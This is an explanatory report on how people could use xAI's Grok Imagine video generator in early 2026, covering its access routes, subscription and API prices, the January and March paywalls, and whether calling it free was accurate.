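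SpaceX's AI division, which includes X and the data centres as well as Grok, had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Imagine made more than 6 billion videos that quarter. SpaceX doesn't break out Imagine's costs, and the loss may have had much more to do with training models and building data centres. But free videos use expensive chips, and in May Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity that includes about 325,000 of its chips. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times the whole AI division's first-quarter revenue.

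OpenAI dropped its video generator, Sora, in March 2026, less than six months after the app's fast start. That removed one of Imagine's best-known competitors.

Imagine survived, but the technology news site The Information reported in November 2026 that about 60 people who had worked on it had lost their jobs. Job cuts are poor evidence about usage, since a company may cut staff on a popular product because it costs too much or because managers want the money for something else, but these cuts do show that the team's jobs weren't safe even after Imagine had produced billions of videos.

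## Where people could use it: X, the Grok app, the website and the API

In early February 2026, people could use Grok Imagine through Grok inside X, the separate Grok phone app, the website grok.com/imagine, or the developer API. Whether they had to pay depended largely on which one they used. X had put part of its image tools behind a subscription in January. The app and the website still had a free tier, while the API charged everyone by the second of video.

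### Grok inside X

Using Grok Imagine through X required an X account. Users could tag Grok's public account in a reply, talk to the built-in chatbot, or pick "Make video with Grok" from the menu on a picture. X based its January restrictions on the differences between these methods.

TechSpot's launch report implied that any X user could make the new clips. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* lists Imagine on X, the website and the app as "free for X Basic and Premium users", with longer videos for Premium. But X Basic was a paid plan at $3 a month. "Free" may mean that the subscription included Imagine at no extra charge, or "Basic" may mean a free account. The article also mentions the closure of Sora, so at least part of it dates from March or later and may not be accurate for the first week of February.

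X also linked to the Grok app. Tech Dev Notes reported in August 2025 that X had begun to show a "Create your own" link under every Imagine video. Tapping it opened the Grok app, where the viewer could see the prompt and make their own version of the video.

### The Grok app and website

The phone app had an Imagine tab where a user could type a prompt, speak one aloud or upload a photograph. Imagine was also available on the website. The app and the website could both create a link for sharing a finished clip, but Tech Dev Notes warned that a user could not withdraw the link.

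Imagine began as a paid feature. In August 2025, Schwartz's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode* reported that only SuperGrok and Premium+ subscribers could open the tab. By October xAI was advertising the tool as free on all its products. The app was still free in January, at least for pictures, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 25 March that xAI had put all of Imagine behind a paywall a few days earlier. Since some free access lasted until March, a person without a subscription could very probably make something with Imagine on 2 February.

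A paying customer can still be treated as a free user after logging in with a different account. Grok accepts several kinds of login, including X, Google and Apple accounts. According to the July 2026 version of xAI's *FAQ*, people who subscribe through X must connect their X account to Grok before the website will recognise the subscription. xAI calls a subscription that seems to disappear under a different login "a common mix-up". If linking worked the same way in February, an X Premium subscriber who opened grok.com with a Google login would have had only free access and might reasonably have complained that the subscription didn't work.

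### What the subscriptions cost

Five subscriptions on sale included some use of Grok or other extras. The monthly and yearly prices for X Basic and Premium come from the technology site Neowin, which copied them from X's support page and lists what subscriptions cost when bought on the web. Tech.co's *Elon Musk Hikes X Premium+ Plan Following Grok 3 Release* gives the price of Premium+, and the blogger Simon Willison recorded both SuperGrok prices when xAI released Grok 4. The video allowances come from Tech Dev Notes.

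| Plan | US price per month | US price per year | Date of price | Imagine videos per day, as listed by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X Basic | $3 | $32 | February 2025 | |
| X Premium | $8 | $84 | February 2025 | 50 |
| X Premium+ | $40 | $395 | February 2025 | 100 |
| SuperGrok | $30 | $300 | July 2025 | 100 |
| SuperGrok Heavy | $300 | $3,000 | July 2025 | 500 |

The prices predate the release but probably still applied. Tech.co's mid-2026 price list, *What Is Grok AI and How Much Does it Cost?*, has the same monthly figures for Premium, Premium+, SuperGrok and Heavy. Schwartz gave a different price for Premium+, $35, in August 2025.

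SuperGrok Lite, a cheaper plan with 480p video, doesn't belong in the table because it came out after the February release. Business Today's *xAI makes Grok affordable with new SuperGrok Lite plan* (2026) dates its introduction to late March. xAI has since renamed its plans, and the "Premium" on its current list is a plan for newcomers to AI that is different from X Premium.

The allowances are less certain than the prices. They date from when clips lasted six seconds, and Tech Dev Notes cautioned that xAI could change them. The more demanding ten-second 720p clips may have had tighter limits. xAI's July 2026 FAQ mentions a cap on 720p videos for each plan, after which the system switches to 480p, but doesn't give the cap's size or start date. The FAQ confirms that each Grok product had its own daily limit until June 2026, when xAI started to replace these limits with a shared weekly allowance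 for paying users.

On these figures, X Premium was by far the cheapest way to make a lot of videos. A subscriber who used the full allowance every day would have made 1,500 videos in a 30-day month at about half a cent each, compared with one cent for SuperGrok and two cents for Heavy. Subscribers would have had to average eight or nine videos a day to make all 1.245 billion themselves, which is well below all three allowances.

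### The restrictions of January 2026

Until early January, anyone with an X account could ask Grok to generate and edit images there for free, within daily limits. On Friday 9 January, after the outcry over sexualised pictures of women and children, Grok's account began answering image requests with a message that 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* reproduces: "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers." The reply invited users to subscribe, and an $8-a-month subscription lifted the block.

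The paywall shut out nearly everyone, since only about four million people subscribed through X, but it did not stop abuse by subscribers. 404 Media pointed out that they could still reply to a stranger's photograph and have Grok alter it. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reported that critics called the step "insulting" and "not effective". According to the broadcaster DW, the company wanted to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool. Payment records can help identify subscribers who abuse it, but only after the harm is done.

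X's safety team announced further limits on Wednesday 14 January. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) notes that this included edits requested by premium subscribers. X also blocked all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal. The safety team confirmed that only subscribers could create or edit images through the Grok account. TechSpot reported within a day or so that people found the ban on revealing edits easy to get around.

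X said the location-based block applied "via the Grok account and in Grok in X", and tied the subscription requirement to the Grok account. It did not extend either rule to the separate app or to grok.com. Bloomberg had found the app still free on the 9th, and Conger and colleagues found that both the app and the website still produced sexual content in private. People who read in January that "Grok" had gone behind a paywall could easily have concluded that Imagine had too.

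X's statement also covered images but not video. Published reports don't show whether free users who were refused a picture by the Grok account could still animate an existing one through the menu on X, or whether they met the same paywall.

All of this happened within the 30 days covered by xAI's figure. Free users could still get images from Grok's account on X for the first six days, until the paywall began on the seventh. The total of 1.245 billion videos therefore can't be cited as the output of a tool that was free everywhere.

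### What a place inside X explains

xAI could use menus on pictures and links under posted clips to advertise Imagine to the roughly 520 million monthly users of X and Grok.

Most people who saw these invitations seem to have ignored them. Social Media Today calculated that about 21% of users used Grok in March, and the equivalent share for December is 17%. The share who made videos was smaller, since many people used Grok only for text.

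People trying the video generator once out of curiosity can't account for the volume either. If all 520 million had made one video each, they would have produced 42% of the total. If only Grok's 89 million users had done so, they would have produced 7%, or 29% if xAI counted four soundtrack versions of each clip separately. The rest has to come from people making many videos, or from automatic and repeated generations. X's size helps explain why so many people came across the tool, but free use, short waits and one-tap generation better explain the high count per person.

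The daily rate of video creation that xAI gave in February was higher than January's average, even though the January paywall had shut out free users of Grok's account on X. This suggests that the app, the website and the menus were the main sources of videos. The evidence is far from conclusive, because output may have dipped in mid-January and recovered after the release of version 1.0, and xAI has not published a breakdown by route.

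### The API and its prices

Developers could use the video model from 28 January, according to xAI's *Release Notes*. They needed an xAI developer account and paid for what they used, but didn't have to subscribe to X or Grok. People who don't write software could make videos in a browser using xAI's hosted console, or through partner platforms, of which xAI named five, including Fal, ComfyUI and HeyGen.

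The API allowed more than the consumer products did. TestingCatalog, a site that follows new AI features, reported that developers could request clips of one to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p, in several aspect ratios, including vertical video for phones. They could also edit existing footage, which kept its original length. xAI therefore chose to limit Grok's own users to ten seconds, since it was already selling 15-second clips to developers.

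xAI's *grok-imagine-video*, the model's page in the developer documentation, lists a price of $0.05 per second at 480p and $0.07 at 720p as of June 2026. Other sources suggest that both prices go back to the launch. Cliprise, a vendor of AI tools, gave the $0.05 rate in a blog post of 3 February. The $4.20 a minute in *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* is the 720p rate multiplied by 60.

| Length of clip | Price at 480p | Price at 720p |
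|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | $0.30 | $0.42 |
| 10 seconds | $0.50 | $0.70 |
| 15 seconds | $0.75 | $1.05 |

xAI charges an extra $0.002 for an input image and $0.01 per second for input video, so animating a photograph for six seconds at 480p costs just over 30 cents, and editing a six-second clip costs 36 cents. These were low prices for the quality. Ten seconds would have cost $2 with Google's Veo 3.1 Preview and $5 with Sora 2 Pro, at the rates given in *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. xAI has charged more for the successor model, version 1.5, which xAI's *grok-imagine-video-1.5* lists at $0.08 per second for 480p and $0.14 for 720p.

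xAI also limited how fast a developer could work. The June page gives a cap of 70 requests a minute, or about 100,000 a day. If the same cap applied in January, more than 400 customers would have had to run at it around the clock to match Imagine's average daily output. Some large customers may have had higher limits.

### What 1.245 billion videos would cost at the list price

At six seconds each, the 1.245 billion clips total 7.47 billion seconds, which would cost $373.5 million at the lower price of $0.05 a second and about $523 million at the 720p price. However, both totals apply the new model's prices to clips made almost entirely with version 0.9, which produced video below 720p.

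xAI did not earn anything like that amount. Free users paid nothing, and subscribers paid a fixed fee however many clips they made. An X Premium subscriber who used the whole daily allowance would have received videos worth $450 a month at the list price for a fee of $8. Few people would have made so many if each had cost 30 cents. SpaceX's accounts give a firmer check. At the same price and length, the more than 6 billion videos of the first quarter would have brought in at least $1.8 billion, over twice the $818 million revenue of the company's entire AI division, X included.

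The list price may be well above what a clip costs xAI to make, or below it to attract customers, and xAI has not disclosed which. Anthropic's later deal for about 325,000 of SpaceX's chips, at $1.25 billion a month, gives a very rough idea of what the computing was worth. Imagine's January output needed an estimated 65,000 chips, a fifth of that number, which would be worth $250 million for the month at the same rate, or 20 cents a clip. That estimate assumed eight chips working on each video. With one chip per video, the result falls to 2.5 cents.

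Even that would overstate what xAI gave up if the chips had no other use in January. SpaceX told investors that the Anthropic deal let it earn money from unused capacity, but that deal came only in May. Running an otherwise idle chip costs little more than the electricity and some wear.

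## What free users got and what required a subscription

People could very probably still make videos with Grok Imagine without paying on 2 February 2026, but press reports point to a six-second limit for free accounts, with ten-second videos reserved for subscribers. The evidence that 720p also required payment is weaker. Musk and xAI had called the tool free several times in 2025, but neither used the word when announcing version 1.0.

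### How a paid feature became free

At first, only subscribers could use Imagine. *Elon Musk makes Grok imagine free worldwide* (Nigam, 2025) dates the launch to 28 July 2025. Reports differ on which subscribers had it. Schwartz named SuperGrok and Premium+, while Social Media Today wrote that it had gone to "X Premium and Grok subscribers", possibly using "X Premium" loosely for all of X's paid plans.

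By 8 August, Musk had made the tool free in the United States for a limited time. Social Media Today reported both limits and added that Imagine would remain a paid add-on. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI opens Grok 4 access to free tier* (2025) reported the same limits on 11 August. *xAI Grok Imagine is now free for all users* (Çıtak, 2025) does not mention the US restriction in its title, and describes Imagine as one of the few tools of its kind open to the public without a subscription or fee.

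Free access then expanded in steps. The Hans India's *Grok Imagine AI Now Free for Android* reported that Android users got free access after iPhone users, again for a limited time according to Musk. Nigam reported that Musk announced on X on 16 August that the tool was free worldwide. Ten days later, Dogra (2025) wrote in *For Limited Time, Make Free AI Videos With Grok Imagine* that everyone could now use it with "no strings attached", although the article's own title described the offer as limited in time.

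Free users got clips of about six seconds, according to Nigam, and Schwartz gives the same length for the subscribers who had the tool at launch. SiliconANGLE wrote that the clips lasted 15 seconds, but the other reports contradict this and it was probably mistaken. So in August 2025 free clips seem to have been as long as paid ones, and subscribers were paying for more videos.

xAI made its broadest offer in October, when it announced version 0.9 as free on all its products, with no country and no end date. But a reader had no firm reason to assume that it would give away every later version on the same terms.

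Social Media Today saw the free period as part of a push to get more people paying for X. SiliconANGLE asked Grok about the reason, and the response was that xAI wanted to turn free users into subscribers. That response isn't evidence of xAI's motive, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of its maker's plans. It is still the obvious explanation, since companies commonly give away a limited version of a product to sell the full one.

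### What reporters wrote about version 1.0

The most specific statement about free accounts is in King of Computer Media's *Major Breakthrough! xAI Unveils Grok Imagine 1.0* (2026), the English version of the KOCPC article from Taiwan. It gives the new maximum video length as ten seconds, or six for free users, and lists no separate resolution for them.

The article has problems as a source. It reads like a machine translation, and its headline gives 12 billion videos instead of 1.2 billion, probably because Chinese has a single word for 100 million and the original counted twelve of them. It also contradicts itself, because a bracketed remark gives free users a six-second limit, but a later passage says "anyone" can type a prompt into the Grok app and get a ten-second video. The six-second remark deserves more weight because the writer was deliberately separating free users from others.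 The site updated the page in August 2026, but free access to Imagine had ended by then, so a limit described as current for free users almost certainly dates from February.

*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that only Premium users could make longer videos. This supports the same division if "X Basic", which the paper uses ambiguously, means an ordinary free account.

Other reports connect version 1.0 with payment more generally. Social Media Today wrote that it was for "a paying X user". Analytics Vidhya's *6 New Features of Grok Imagine 1.0* (2026) described it as part of the paid SuperGrok package. The Biggish, an obscure news site, complained of "premium paywalls and tight daily quotas" in *xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 ships 720p video generation*. TechSpot wrote that users on X could now make ten-second clips at 720p, which suggests that payment was not required.

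| Report | Who could use it | Way in | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| King of Computer Media | free and paying users | Grok app | six seconds free, ten otherwise |
| *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* | "X Basic" and Premium users | X, website and app | longer videos for Premium |
| Social Media Today | paying X users | X | not given |
| Analytics Vidhya | SuperGrok subscribers | Grok | not given |
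| The Biggish | Premium users | not given | about 10 videos a day at 720p, or 200 at 480p |
| TechSpot | users on X | X | ten seconds, 720p |

Part of the disagreement arises because people could use the tool through either X or the Grok app. Social Media Today was writing about X, which had put image requests to Grok's account behind a subscription three weeks earlier. King of Computer Media was writing about the Grok app, which Bloomberg had found was still free in January, at least for pictures. X could have had a paywall at the same time as the app had a six-second limit. TechSpot's sentence is compatible with either account, since X subscribers are also X users.

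Differences between countries probably explain less. The worldwide offer of free access was nearly six months old by February, and King of Computer Media did not present the six-second limit as specific to Taiwan. xAI had treated countries differently before, though, giving Americans free access about a week before everyone else in August 2025.

At least one user had the ten-second setting six days before xAI announced it. King of Computer Media reproduces a post of 27 January in which a Japanese user, MISA, thanks Musk and Grok for the new option to choose ten seconds. She doesn't mention whether she was paying. Anyone who couldn't find the setting in late January may have had a free account, or may not have received the update yet.

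Only The Biggish gives figures that bear on 720p. It reports an allowance of 10 videos a day at 720p or 200 at 480p, a twentyfold difference that is hard to explain by cost. A 720p frame has a little over twice as many pixels, and xAI charged developers only 40% more for 720p video. The site also wrongly assigned the 1.245 billion videos to the platform's first 30 days. Still, xAI later capped 720p videos for subscribers. If it was already doing so in February, it would have been odd to give free users much 720p video.

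One source directly reports the six-second limit and another probably confirms it, but the evidence for a 720p restriction is little more than an inference. Social Media Today, King of Computer Media and *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* do not describe signing in with a free account to see which settings were locked.

### How much less a free clip contained

The size of the gap between free and paid access depends on whether free users were limited only to shorter videos or also to lower resolution. A video's total pixel count is its width × height × frames per second × length in seconds. A ten-second 720p clip at 24 frames a second, a common rate, has 1,280 × 720 × 24 × 10, or about 221 million, pixels.

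| What the free clip may have been | Pixels at 24 frames a second | Pixels in the ten-second 720p clip, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Six seconds at 720p | 133 million | 1.67 times as many |
| Ten seconds at 480p | 98 million | 2.25 times as many |
| Six seconds at 480p | 59 million | 3.75 times as many |
| Six seconds at the frame size of September 2025 | 46 million | 4.8 times as many |

The frame rate doesn't affect the ratios if it is the same for both clips. The third row applies if free users had both limits. The last row uses the 464-by-688-pixel frame that Tech Dev Notes recorded before version 0.9, and applies only if free accounts still got something close to the old output.

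A ten-second clip at 720p has 3.75 times as many pixels as a six-second clip at 480p, but the difference in quality is smaller than that, particularly on a phone, and a bad prompt produces a bad clip at any size. xAI charged developers about 2.3 times as much for the larger clip, which also suggests a smaller gap.

The extra four seconds probably mattered more to people who wanted their characters to talk. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, six seconds is enough for 15 words, or one short line, and ten seconds is enough for 25, or a line and a reply.

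Free users could get around the length limit by saving a finished clip, uploading its last frame as the starting picture for another clip, and joining the two. Two six-second clips joined this way run for twelve seconds. The join may show, though, because a single frame doesn't record how things were moving in the first clip, and the music or a voice may change abruptly. Resolution is harder to fix. Software can enlarge a 480p video to 720p, but it has to estimate the missing detail.

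### Was it fair to call the tool free?

Calling Grok Imagine "free" is easy to defend, because someone without a subscription could type a sentence into the Grok app and receive a finished video with sound. Free clips were as long as those Musk had offered everyone in August, and xAI had not promised free ten-second clips. Free users may also have gained better audio, one of the release's three advertised improvements. Audio quality depends on the model rather than on a user setting, so free accounts would have had the improvement if they ran version 1.0 with a six-second limit.

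xAI's short post about version 1.0, however, advertised ten-second videos and 720p resolution and ended with "Try it now" and a link. It did not mention that these features might require a subscription. Storyboard18 reported Musk's comment that the version was "now in wide release", which made the features sound generally available. Many readers had known Imagine as a free tool since the previous August. A person who followed the link with a free account could reasonably feel misled on finding a six-second limit, and adding the words "for subscribers" to the post would have prevented this.

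Musk had earlier offered Imagine free for a limited time, but the reports of his offer give no end date. Six months later, users could not tell from those reports whether the offer was still running or whether it covered the new version.

On balance, calling Grok Imagine "free to try" was accurate in February 2026, but calling it simply "free" was misleading if that referred to the advertised settings. xAI can be criticized for what it left out. However, every known use of "free" by Musk or the company came months earlier and concerned an older model, so the evidence doesn't support the stronger accusation that xAI promoted ten-second 720p video as free and then charged for it.

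This conclusion depends on the six-second report being right. If free accounts could make ten-second clips at 720p, even just two or three a day, then xAI left out nothing important and Social Media Today's aside was right only about X. If Analytics Vidhya was right that version 1.0 was available only to SuperGrok subscribers, the omission was worse, because free users would have followed the link and got the old model.

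### The end of free video in March 2026

Free access lasted about six or seven weeks after the release. LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026) reported on 24 March that free users who submitted a request now got a prompt to subscribe. The restriction covered both images and video. An xAI employee who posts as YknZhu had confirmed on X that Imagine would be paid-only "in the near term", without saying when that might change. X Daily News, an account that covers X, attributed the restriction to user growth.

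LatestLY rated its own article three out of five for reliability because xAI had made no official statement. That caution is fair, but an employee's confirmation is better evidence than rumour, and PiunikaWeb independently described the same paywall a day later. The exact date is less certain. Mussel (2026), in *Grok Just Locked Its Best Features Behind a Paywall*, dates the change to 19 March and complains that xAI made it without a blog post or a warning. Mussel is a company founder writing on his own blog, which would be a weak source alone, but his date fits PiunikaWeb's "a few days earlier". xAI may also have introduced the paywall gradually, so that users met it on different days.

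Going by Mussel's date, the "limited time" that Musk announced in August 2025 lasted a little over seven months in the United States. xAI also released the cheaper SuperGrok Lite plan in late March, so people who had just lost free video could soon buy a limited version of it for less than the standard SuperGrok price. xAI hasn't said that it planned the two changes together, but the timing is consistent with wanting free users to start paying.

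The paywall also makes the later usage figures harder to interpret. SpaceX reported an average of more than 2 billion videos a month for the first quarter of 2026, but free users could no longer make any for roughly the last twelve days of that quarter. If total output fell when they lost access, it must have been higher in February and early March than the average suggests. If it didn't fall, subscribers and outside developers were making far more videos than they had in January.

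Free accounts still had little or no video by autumn. Godwin (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Grok*, an Engadget article of 11 October on what was free, called the free tier "pretty limited". According to 24matins' *Grok* (2026), published in France two days later, free users could chat, talk to Grok by voice and use some of its search functions, up to a quota that changed with demand. Image and video generation required a paid plan, apart from a few occasional extras. The article doesn't specify what these were, so free users may sometimes have been able to make a video.

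The company, by then using the name SpaceXSI, changed its plans again that same week. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), dated 12 October, combined Grok, X's paid features and the coding tool Cursor in one set of plans. The free plan included "Daily access to Grok", a small allowance for coding and ordinary use of X. The announcement separately listed image and video generation among Grok's features, which, taken literally, would give free users some video generation. But SpaceXSI did not mention video in the free plan, so the conditions for using it remained vague, much as they were in February.

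A price list from the following month makes free video look less likely. *Grok Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, in the software directory Tools.us.org, copied its terms from the company's pricing page on 5 November. The free plan offered "limited chat and agent requests", while the $8 Plus plan explicitly included Imagine in its usage pool. The summary is short, so the free plan may still have included Imagine, but someone who wanted to make videos in late 2026 should have expected to pay at least $8 a month.

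### How to check an offer like this

With a new account and a computer, a reporter could have answered most of the questions about what was free in February in an hour. The same test works for any video generator advertised as free.

1. Create a new account with no payment card and no link to an existing subscription. For Grok, this means not connecting an X account that already pays for Premium.
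2. Write down the date, the country, the device and the version of the app. Companies often release a feature to some users before others.
3. Try every way in separately. For Imagine in February 2026, that meant the menus in X, the Grok app and the website.
4. Open the settings for length and resolution before making anything. Take a screenshot of the options, including any that ask for a subscription when selected.
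5. Make a clip at the highest settings available and download the original file. A copy posted on a social network won't do, because the network may have compressed or resized it.
6. Look at the file's properties for its width, height and duration. A widescreen 720p video should measure about 1,280 by 720 pixels, and a vertical one about 720 by 1,280.
7. Keep making clips until the service refuses, and note the number and the wording of the refusal. Check the size of the last few files too, since a service may lower the resolution after a certain number without stopping.
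8. Repeat the test the next day, and if possible with another person's free account. This shows whether the limit resets daily and whether the first account was typical.

The downloaded file is better evidence of the resolution a user received than the label in the menu. Its dimensions don't show how much detail the model produced, though, because a service can enlarge a smaller video to 720p before delivering it. Comparing a free clip with one made from the same starting picture on a paid account would give some idea of whether the free one looks softer.

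Nobody can run this test on the February offer now, but old files could still help. A clip that a free user downloaded between 2 February and mid-March 2026 would disprove the six-second limit if it ran for ten seconds and came straight from Imagine. If it was 720p, it would show that at least some free users had the higher resolution. A six-second clip at 480p would prove much less, because the user might have chosen those settings. In every case, the owner would need to show that the account had no subscription at the time.
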